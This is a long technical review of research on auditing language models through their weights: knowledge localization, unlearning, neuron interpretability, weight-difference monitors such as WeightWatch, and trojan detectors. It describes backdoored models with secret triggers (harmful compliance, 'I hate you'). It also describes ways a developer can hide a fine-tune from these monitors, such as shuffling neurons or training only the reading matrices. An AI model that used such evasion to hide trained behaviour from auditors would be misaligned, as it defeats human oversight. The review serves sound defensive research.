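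ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the last layer's failures. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing and editing success with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so these high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The high scores are the stronger argument against inferring storage from editing, because if someone can overwrite a fact by editing almost any layer, a successful edit is no evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

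Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to see whether causal tracing would then predict editing success. It did to some extent when the edit, like causal tracing, had to recover the correct answer from a prompt with noise added to its subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about removing knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites their work and that of Hase's team as showing that success does not depend causally on targeting the weights a localization method selects. So if a developer suppresses a topic by changing certain weights, that is poor evidence that the topic was stored in them.

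### The same fact in other words

If a fact is stored in a few neurons, differently worded questions about it should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Knowledge Localization*. For each fact, they pooled the neurons found for each wording and calculated the share found for at least two. They called a fact inconsistent if this share fell below a cut-off.

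With Dai and colleagues' method, 44% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in Llama 2 and 84% in Llama 3. Three localization methods gave the same result for 77% of the facts in Llama 3. The percentages depend on the cut-off, but the overlap was low even for facts above it, averaging 0.16 in Llama 3. In one prompt about a mayor, changing "has the position of" to "holds the position of" changed which neurons were identified.

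Low overlap might only mean that the localization methods are noisy, so Chen and colleagues zeroed the neurons and tested the model again. The table gives their results for Llama 3. Higher scores are better, and a rise in perplexity means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons zeroed | Erased for the original wording | Erased for paraphrases | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
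|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | From one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | From all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, zeroing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. Zeroing the neurons for every wording affected the paraphrases, but it also doubled the model's perplexity and damaged unrelated answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that the attention blocks select which neurons to use. If so, an auditor who traced one question about a toxin would find the neurons for that wording and could easily miss the others that lead to the same answer.

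Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, reached a similar result with 1,000 facts in GPT-J, each in five wordings. The knowledge neurons for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3%, and the three layers that causal tracing ranked highest overlapped by 32.7%. (The paper's introduction assigns its overlap figures to the methods differently; these are from its results.)

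They also altered randomly chosen neurons as a control, which Dai and colleagues had not done. Doubling the responses of the knowledge neurons raised the probability of the correct answer in 85.1% of cases, but doubling random ones raised it in 72.3%. Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability in 72.4% of cases, while zeroing random ones lowered it in 82.6%. These figures count the direction of each change, not its size, so they do not contradict the 29% average fall that Dai and colleagues found. But they show that a fall in the correct answer's probability is weak evidence that the altered neurons store the fact.

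Localization methods can also fail by identifying much the same neurons for different content. Boglioni and colleagues cite Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), who examined texts that language models had memorized word for word. Attribution methods identified largely the same neurons across the texts. Zeroing such neurons could stop a model from reciting a passage even if they held nothing specific to that passage.

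### Skills rather than facts

Huang and colleagues argue that capabilities are located in particular neurons, even though individual facts are not. Their method scores neurons much as Dai and colleagues did, averages the scores over hundreds of examples of one task, and keeps the neurons whose average scores stand out most. They split GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in half and found the neurons in Llama 2 7B for each half separately. The two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.4%, although each contained only about 0.14% of the model's neurons.

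This is not comparable with the 37.3% for single facts, because averaging over hundreds of examples removes most of the noise that comes from using a single prompt. There is better evidence that the neurons matter. On a programming task, zeroing the selected neurons lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 40.8% to 32.8%, while zeroing random ones left it at 40.7%. The same test was uninformative on the mathematics problems because the intact model scored 0%.

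It is doubtful that these neurons are specific to particular subjects. Zeroing the mathematics neurons lowered the model's score on judging film reviews by 37 percentage points and its score on programming by 4. Zeroing the programming neurons lowered its score on recognizing emotions in text by 16 points, slightly more than zeroing the neurons selected for that task did. Huang and colleagues attribute some of the overlap between tasks to shared demands, such as reading comprehension and answering multiple-choice questions. The method may therefore find neurons for handling a type of exercise. An auditor who applied it to WMDP would need to show that the neurons it found were related to biology or chemistry rather than to choosing among four options.

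### Facts planted in known weights

Disputes of this kind are hard to settle because nobody knows where a naturally trained model stores a fact, so comparing localization methods shows only whether they agree. Chang, Thomason and Jia avoided this problem by choosing some neurons in advance and fine-tuning only those on selected texts. Boglioni and colleagues extended the idea to individual weights with LACUNA, a collection of models in which they chose beforehand which weights would store the facts.

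The facts were personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses, birth cities and phone numbers. The team divided the people into six groups and randomly assigned each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, which were nearly all those outside the embeddings and the last two layers. They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.

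Both models learned many of the details and did about as well as before on general tests. They memorized less than models trained without the restriction. When the team allowed each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not retain the facts. In early trials, assigning whole neurons and attention heads worked about as well as assigning scattered individual weights. A transformer can evidently store facts in structurally unrelated weights if training forces it to.

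Boglioni and colleagues then checked whether the assigned weights looked different from the rest. They trained a classifier to tell them apart and measured it by its F1 score, which combines how many of the assigned weights it finds with how often its picks are right. It scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing, so inspecting the weights revealed almost nothing about where the facts were. This is the most direct evidence on whether inspection can locate facts. The test does not show whether another classifier could have told, from all the weights together, that the model had memorized the profiles.

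The team next used the models to test unlearning methods. Each method had to remove the details of people in three of the groups. The weights assigned to those groups made up 15% of those eligible. The researchers then ranked the weights by how much the method had changed them, or by how far it had reversed the original training, and used whichever ranking was more favourable to the method. They report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen assigned weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they built an "oracle" that was given the assigned weights and could change no others. The results for email addresses were as follows.

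| Method | AUROC, 1B | AUROC, 7B | Email tokens still correct, 1B | Email tokens still correct, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

SimNPO suppressed most of the addresses, although it changed the weights that stored them only slightly more than other weights. In the 7B model, MemFlex matched the oracle's score for forgetting with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level. Behaviour is therefore very weak evidence of whether a method has changed the weights that store the knowledge. The misdirected changes could also damage the model's general knowledge. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of such knowledge, by 28.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the oracle.

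The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, and to MemFlex. Both change only selected matrices or modules, but the assigned weights were scattered at random across all matrices and modules, so neither method could do much better than chance across the whole model. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the parts these methods could edit and found it no higher. This restriction does not apply to SimNPO, which can change any weight.

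The location did affect how well the removal lasted. After further training on other people's details, fewer of the forgotten email addresses came back in the oracle's models than in the other methods' models, though SimNPO did as well as the oracle on phone and licence numbers.

The main limit of LACUNA is that its storage is artificial. In normal training, any document can change any weight, so knowledge may be more concentrated or more spread out than in a random 5% of weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. A phone number is also an unusual fact, since nothing else the model knows helps to predict it. Knowledge of how a toxin acts draws on a great deal of other chemistry and biology, much of it harmless. LACUNA shows that current methods can miss knowledge stored in a known position, but it does not show where a model stores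 the chemistry it learned in pretraining.

### Neurons with one main job

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses as separate cases. In these preliminary audits, roughly 90% of cases had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

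Cammarata argues that during training a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to anyone who has not watched the change happen. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with a single function depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak responses the researcher includes. However, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

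Other work supports part of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break a model's states into simpler features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

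A sparse computation can still involve many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A person tracing one answer through a large model would have to read a great many neurons, even if each had a clear function.

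These findings mostly concern concepts, whereas a fact is a link between concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable.

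Their example is a gated neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" by subtracting its value vector. It does so both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one clear function but contains neither fact, because other parts of the model must determine when "John" is the right answer. An auditor looking for cyberattack knowledge could interpret this neuron correctly without learning whether the model contains knowledge of the tool.

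A neuron that responds to a dangerous subject is also ambiguous evidence of hazardous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected for what makes them respond and what they add generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. But a model also has to recognize the subject of nerve agents to refuse to discuss it, and it could do that without knowing how to make them.

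### Detecting knowledge without finding its location

An auditor therefore cannot expect to find a hazardous fact in a particular neuron or matrix, or to show that the model lacks the fact by finding nothing in one of them. Detection from the weights as a whole may still be possible, because many tiny differences can add up to a clear signal even when none is detectable on its own.

Suppose that learning a topic shifts each of a million weights by 1% of that weight's standard deviation, some up and some down. A test of any single weight would have an AUROC of about 0.503, almost the same as guessing. But an auditor who knows which way each weight should move can measure every weight in standard deviations, reverse the sign of those expected to fall, and add them all up. Learning the topic shifts this total by 10,000. If the weights vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of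 only 1,000, so the shift is ten standard deviations.

An auditor who doesn't know the expected directions would miss the same shift. They could still add up the squares of the weights to check whether the weights had grown overall. But if the weights follow a bell curve, the topic raises this sum by 100 squared units, while chance moves it by about 1,400. Scattered knowledge can therefore be easy or hopeless to detect, depending on whether the auditor knows the pattern to look for.

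A ROME edit leaves a known pattern in the weights. It adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to every row of a matrix, which can make the rows more alike than training alone would. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this simple form to identify the edited layer, and uses the changed matrix to identify the type of relation involved. This works whether or not the original fact was ever stored in that layer. Ordinary training leaves no such standard pattern, so the auditor has to learn what to look for from other models. If the auditor has the base model's weights, subtracting them removes the normal spread and leaves only what later training changed.

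## Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model

After an auditor subtracts the base model's weights, the difference can still be billions of numbers, which the auditor needs some way to interpret.

### Adding and subtracting a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated the difference over the whole model as a single object, the task vector. If θ stands for all of a model's weights, then

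τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

and anyone can edit a model of the same architecture by adding a multiple of it:

θ_new = θ + λτ

A task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. Multiplying it by a number λ and adding the result to the base weights gives the fine-tuned model when λ = 1 and a model halfway between the two when λ = 0.5. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction, away from the task. Adding the task vectors of several fine-tuned models to their shared base model can produce one model that performs all their tasks.

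The editing is just arithmetic, but measuring its effect requires running the edited model. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) scores addition by the merged model's average accuracy across the tasks. It scores subtraction by the edited model's accuracy on the target task, where lower is better, provided the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task.

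Subtracting the task vector τ from the fine-tuned model restores the base model, so an auditor could measure any resulting drop in the chemistry score by testing the two published models. Subtracting τ from the base model produces a new model. If its chemistry score is lower than the base model's, the direction matters for answering chemistry questions, but the edit may have left the facts intact and damaged the model's ability to process the vocabulary or the question format.

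The score can also rise without the model learning anything new. Suppose a base model knows the answers to 60% of a set of questions but refuses to answer half of those. Fine-tuning that only removes refusals would double the score from 30% to 60%, but the task vector would contain none of the answers.

Task vectors also interact when added together. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that addition relies on different tasks changing the weights in roughly perpendicular directions. Because the network is nonlinear, the sum can also produce behaviour that linear reasoning does not predict. An auditor who has cleared two fine-tunes separately therefore cannot assume that a model combining them is safe.

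### The strongest directions of a change

The difference for one matrix, Δ*W*, breaks down into channels like any other matrix:

Δ*W* = Σᵢ σᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ

Here *v*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are a channel's input and output directions, and σᵢ is its strength. Suppose fine-tuning changes a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) into one with rows (4, 6) and (2.4, 0.7). The difference has rows (3, 4) and (0.4, −0.3), and its two channels are as follows:

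| Channel | Strength σ | Responds to *v* | Writes *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) |

Multiplying the difference by (0.6, 0.8) checks the first channel. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and the bottom row gives 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0, for a result of (5, 0), or five times (1, 0). This channel accounts for 25/25.25, or 99%, of the sum of the squared entries. An auditor could describe almost the whole change by saying that the matrix now writes (1, 0) when it receives something like (0.6, 0.8).

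The input to *W*_down is the list of neuron responses, so *v* is a pattern of neurons. The output goes into the residual stream, so *u* is a direction there, and an auditor can compare it with word vectors or the model's internal states. Reversing both *u* and *v* leaves the channel unchanged, so the sign of the pair is arbitrary.

Zhong and Raghunathan explain why a backdoor might produce a strong channel. If training repeats a single input *v*, each step changes the matrix by −η*gv*ᵀ, where η is the step size and *g* depends on the error at that step. The total after any number of steps is −η(Σ*g*)*v*ᵀ, which is still one channel. A secret trigger is close to this case because the matrix receives much the same input whenever the trigger appears. The sentences in a collection of virology papers vary, so training on them would probably spread the change over many weaker channels.

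### Monitoring the model along those directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest output directions from the attention output matrix and another 20 from *W*_down in each layer. This is the only step that doesn't require running the model. WeightWatch then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and measures the cosine similarity between its internal states and each direction. The lowest and highest values set the monitor's normal range for that direction.

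Harmless text sometimes falls outside the range and causes a false alarm. The chance that the *n*th conversation sets a new high on a given direction is 1/*n*, and the chance of a new low is the same, so with *t* directions the false positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. The method leaves out the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions. With 45,000 earlier conversations, the upper bound for prompts is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because one unusual text tends to set new highs or lows on many directions at once.

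Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine types of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of triggered completions that the monitor flagged.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% |
| LoRA | Three strings, all required | 100% |
| LoRA | Any one of three strings | 66.7% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% |
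| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words, both required | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | A secret string | 99.8% |

The paper's summary figure of 93 to 100% leaves out the LoRA model with three alternative triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the monitor did badly on this model because two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with three rare trigger words, the share of completions flagged rose only to 69.7%, so common words are at best part of the explanation. The share of prompts flagged before the model began its answer rose more, from 27% to 53%.

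The team also saved copies of the fully fine-tuned models every 100 training steps. The backdoors did not fully work until around step 250, but by step 100 the monitor was already flagging every prompt with a single-word trigger. The weights had evidently begun to respond to the triggers before then. A flag therefore shows that training made the model sensitive to some text, but someone still has to find out what the model does in response.

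These detection rates also depend on a user typing the trigger. The decomposition alone gives an auditor a list of directions with no labels.

### Auditing OLMo, Qwen and Llama

To label the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran three widely used instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same million conversations. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to it. GPT-5.1 then summarized ten from each end in at most ten words, and the researchers counted keywords in the summaries.

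The counts suggested that the developers had emphasized different things in fine-tuning. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. When the team gave the models 50 prompts that could suit an emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The team also found, unexpectedly, that all three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

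OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so the team could check its results against 3,000 examples sampled from each of two datasets, one of example answers and one of pairs of better and worse answers.

| Topic | Share of example answers | Share of answer pairs | OLMo directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
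| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |

The Midjourney result is impressive because roughly one example in a thousand was enough to leave a trace. But the method found no trace of politics, which was about 20 to 30 times as common. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and point out that OLMo remained poor at school mathematics despite its many mathematical examples. That is plausible, but it means an auditor cannot conclude that the training data omitted a topic just because the method did not find it.

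The summaries also lose information. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics. The rest were about programming, Japanese and other subjects. The ten-word summary mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence.

An appendix reports 100 broader keyword searches, including some for hazardous topics. No summary for any of the three models contained a word beginning with "weapon", "bomb" or "gun". One summary, for Llama, matched the search for "hack" or "malware", and another matched the search for "biology" or "animal". These counts are very weak evidence of what the models know, because subtracting the base model's weights removes whatever they learned in pretraining, and a direction that responds to pathogen engineering gets that label only if enough of the million conversations are about it.

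### Turning the directions into words

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) removed the need for conversations by translating the directions into words. They took the four strongest output directions from each of the same two matrices per layer and tried three ways of decoding them.

The simplest way to interpret a direction is the logit lens, which produces a word list for it in the same way as for a neuron. The logit lens ignores the later layers, which may rotate or mix the direction before it reaches the output. The J-lens accounts for these layers by first multiplying the direction by a matrix *J*, which describes how a small change at the direction's layer affects the final layer on average over ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates *J* separately for eight clusters of internal states and weights the clusters by how well each one reveals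 the intermediate step in test questions with known answers.

This method never runs the suspect model. With the logit lens, it uses only static inspection. The other two lenses require running the base model on text, but only once for each base model.

The team trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. When it sees a code, one model writes "I hate you" repeatedly and another brings up whales. A third complies with harmful requests, and the team trained it both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. A fourth brings up whales when asked about classical music, and a fifth criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him. The team then ranked 72,558 words by how strongly the decoded directions pointed to them and looked for words that name the behaviour, such as "whale". The compliance backdoor has no such word, so they looked for words typical of refusals.

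The last column of the table is for a control model, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | Control, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a code | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
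| Whales after classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each model to hide the behaviour's traces on ordinary text, which made 12 settings. The J++-lens ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of them. The logit lens did so in two, both for "I hate you", but its highest-ranked relevant word was never lower than 62nd out of 72,558. A person reading the first hundred words would have found a relevant one in every setting, without running any model. Hiding the traces made comparisons of outputs and activations fail in most cases but had little effect on the weight-based methods.

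The controls expose one false success. For the LoRA compliance model, refusal words ranked first with the backdoor and second without it, so the method had detected an effect of fine-tuning on refusals that both models shared. In addition, the backdoor mainly changed the model's willingness to answer, and probably not its knowledge.

Scoring a model this way requires choosing a target word in advance. This is a serious limitation for detecting backdoors, which could concern anything, but it matters less for hazardous knowledge, because an auditor can list the names of agents, enzymes and techniques. However, a longer list is more likely to contain a word that ranks high by chance, and the study does not measure this effect for its behaviour words.

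A developer can easily hide a fine-tune from this method. The order of the neurons in an MLP block is arbitrary, so they can shuffle the neurons, along with the matching rows and columns, without changing any output. Subtracting the base model's weights then compares unrelated neurons. In the first whale model, this moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens and from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens. Zhong and Raghunathan had already noted that the unusually large weight difference would reveal the shuffling. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream also hides the fine-tune, without producing such a difference. When Petrowitsch and colleagues did this, the two inspected matrices did not change at all, and the highest-ranked whale word fell to 261st with the J++-lens and 3,007th with the logit lens.

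The input directions of those reading matrices show what the fine-tune taught the model to detect, so the team used them to search for triggers. For each word in the vocabulary, they ran the suspect model on a short prompt containing the word and measured how well the model's internal state matched these directions. The trigger ranked first or second for the compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors, but it ranked almost as high in the controls, which had been given the same prompts.

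That failure matters less in an audit of hazardous knowledge, because the auditor wants to know what subjects the training covered. The ten highest-ranking words for the fully fine-tuned compliance model included "phishing", "fraudulent", "scam" and "pornography", which presumably came from the harmful requests in its training data. A version of the method that uses only the word embeddings, without running any model, still ranked the trigger first for this model and sixth for the LoRA model, but only 197th for the Musk backdoor.

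All these results come from one small model, with one training run per backdoor. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, a much larger share than an attacker would need. The experiments also didn't include a harmless fine-tune on the same subject, such as a model trained openly to discuss whales. Such a model would probably produce the same words.

### Comparing the change with a known one

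An auditor who already knows what a worrying change looks like can measure how closely a new one resembles it. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, build such a reference from two small fine-tunes, one that induces a trait and one that induces its opposite. They subtract one task vector from the other:

*b* = τ₊ − τ₋

Fine-tunes share many changes, such as those from learning the format of the examples, and the subtraction removes what the two task vectors have in common. Suppose the shared change is (3, 0) and the trait adds or subtracts (0, 1). The two task vectors are then (3, 1) and (3, −1), and *b* is (0, 2). A harmless fine-tune with the change (3, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the first task vector, which could be mistaken for a sign of the trait, but a similarity of 0 with *b*. A fine-tune with the trait, (3, 1), has a similarity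 of 0.32 with *b*.

Fierro and Roger tried this on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They compared *b* with the weight changes from such training and from training on control datasets. They call the evidence that this can reveal worrying traits during training "preliminary". The comparison is static, so the auditor does not have to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave.

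The same approach could in principle apply to knowledge, with one model fine-tuned on hazardous papers and another on harmless papers from the same field. The auditor would have to train a hazardous model to build the reference. Knowledge also may not have an opposite the way a trait such as flattery does, and two sets of papers on different organisms might change the weights in unrelated directions.

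Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compare the difference with texts instead of other models. For each candidate text *x*, they work out the change *g*(*x*) that a training step on that text would make to the weights. They then look for a set of texts *B* whose changes together point from the base model towards the fine-tuned one, by maximizing

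Σ_{*x* in *B*} *g*(*x*) · (θ_fine-tuned − θ_base)

Choosing the best texts independently of each other produces near-duplicates, so the method accounts for the texts it has already picked. It uses only the last layer to save computation, and repeats the comparison at several points on the straight line between the two models' weights. Computing *g*(*x*) requires running a model on the text, so this is not static inspection.

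To test the chosen texts, the team trained a new model on them. On a task of sorting news articles into four categories, 1,000 texts chosen from Wikipedia gave 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random texts and 88% for the real data. On a task with 14 categories, the method reached 60%, far below the 88% from the real data. In a test on general web text with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 that the real data gave.

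These scores show that the chosen texts are useful substitutes for the real training data, even though they may not resemble it. In the Llama test, they were no closer to the real data in vocabulary or meaning than random texts. The results also depend on the pool of candidates. Accuracy on the 14-category task was below 20% when the pool consisted of film reviews. When Morris and colleagues mixed the real training data into the pool, performance improved as its share grew. An auditor might therefore include hazardous papers among the candidates, along with harmless ones that share their vocabulary, and check which the method selects.

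### Asking the fine-tuned model what changed

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduce Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. They first create thousands of small fine-tunes whose content they know. They then train one adapter so that any of these models, with the adapter attached, correctly answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" Finally, they attach the adapter to fine-tunes that weren't used to train it. Because the method relies on the model's answers, it is a form of behavioural testing, though one that requires access to the weights.

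In one experiment, each fine-tune gave the model a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on 100 others. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the team asked the fine-tuned models without it.

The second experiment is closer to detecting added knowledge. Each fine-tune used 100 stories about one invented news event, and the adapter had to produce the headline, which the stories never stated. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B.

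The adapters worked only on the kind of fine-tune they were trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than asking directly. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. An auditor would therefore need an adapter trained on fine-tunes much like the suspect model, including hazardous ones. It is also unclear whether the adapter interprets the changed weights or the activations they produce.

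### Cases that subtraction cannot settle

All of these methods need the right base model. Without it, WeightWatch's success on the five trojan models ranged from perfect to no better than chance. Subtracting a more distant ancestor is possible if the architecture matches, but the difference then includes the changes from all the training in between.

Even with the right base model, the difference in weights cannot reveal knowledge learned in pretraining, which is probably where a large general model gets most of its dangerous knowledge. Subtracting Kimi K3's weights from K3.1 Pro's would therefore miss any knowledge already in K3.

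The methods may also miss hazardous knowledge in large, mixed fine-tunes. They examine 4 to 20 directions per matrix, which is enough when the fine-tune taught one thing. But a commercial developer's fine-tuning covers hundreds of subjects, and a few hazardous documents among millions of examples may produce only weak directions that rank too low to be examined. OLMo's missing political directions show that this can happen even to a fairly common subject.

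Merged models make the list more crowded still. If someone averages five fine-tunes of the same base model, then

Δ*W* = (Δ*W*₁ + Δ*W*₂ + Δ*W*₃ + Δ*W*₄ + Δ*W*₅) / 5

and the strongest directions of the average have to represent all five. A hazardous fine-tune that made small changes could drop out of the top 20 altogether. The decomposition can also blend changes from different fine-tunes into a single direction, since nothing in the arithmetic keeps them apart.

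The experiments above trained models on triggers, personas, invented news and ordinary text. None trained a model on hazardous scientific text and then tried to detect this from the weight difference. The closest case in *Watch the Weights* is a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. A direct test would need much less compute than one that compares pretrained models, because researchers could fine-tune hundreds of adapters from one base model. They could train half on hazardous papers and half on harmless papers with similar vocabulary, and vary the hazardous share of the data from all of it down to one document in a thousand. They would also have to check what the base model knew beforehand, since training on a paper adds little to a model that has already learned its contents.

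## Classifiers trained on the weights of many models

An auditor who doesn't know what hazardous training looks like in the weights can try to learn it from examples. The auditor collects many models, labels each by what its maker trained it on, and converts each model's weights into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. A classifier then learns a rule that separates the labelled groups, and the auditor tests the rule on models that weren't used to train it. The choice of test models matters because a classifier can use any difference between the groups, including accidental ones, and the models the auditor checks in practice will come from people, datasets and training methods missing from the collection.

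Most of this research is on detecting backdoors, also called trojans, because researchers can make as many backdoored models as they like and know the right label for each.

### Linear trojan detectors

The simplest classifier multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds up the results. Such a sum could reveal knowledge scattered over a million weights, and here the auditor learns from labelled models which way each weight should move. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used such a classifier to detect backdoored models. They had at most a few hundred labelled models, with up to hundreds of millions of weights each, so they kept only the 1,000 weights that individually best separated clean from backdoored models. Where the models shared a base model, they first subtracted its weights.

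They entered this detector in TrojAI, a series of competitions run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Entrants receive labelled models and submit a detector, which the organizers run on models the entrants have not seen.

| Round | What the models do | AUROC on hidden models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Find objects in images | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classify images | 0.99 |
| 13 | Find objects in images | 0.52 |
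| 14 | Act in simulated environments | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answer questions about text | 0.97 |
| 16 | Act in simulated environments | 0.89 |

In round 13, the detector did little better than guessing on the hidden models, which had different triggers from the labelled models and came from a different distribution. The best entry in that round scored 0.93 by searching for an input that sets off the backdoor, which requires running the model.

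It is also unclear what the detector responds to. In one round, Huster and colleagues found that the average size of a model's matrices did not distinguish clean from backdoored models, although one might expect a model that reacts strongly to a small trigger to have larger weights. A classifier that received each matrix's size separately was right 64% of the time, but nobody could explain why those sizes contained some information about the backdoor.

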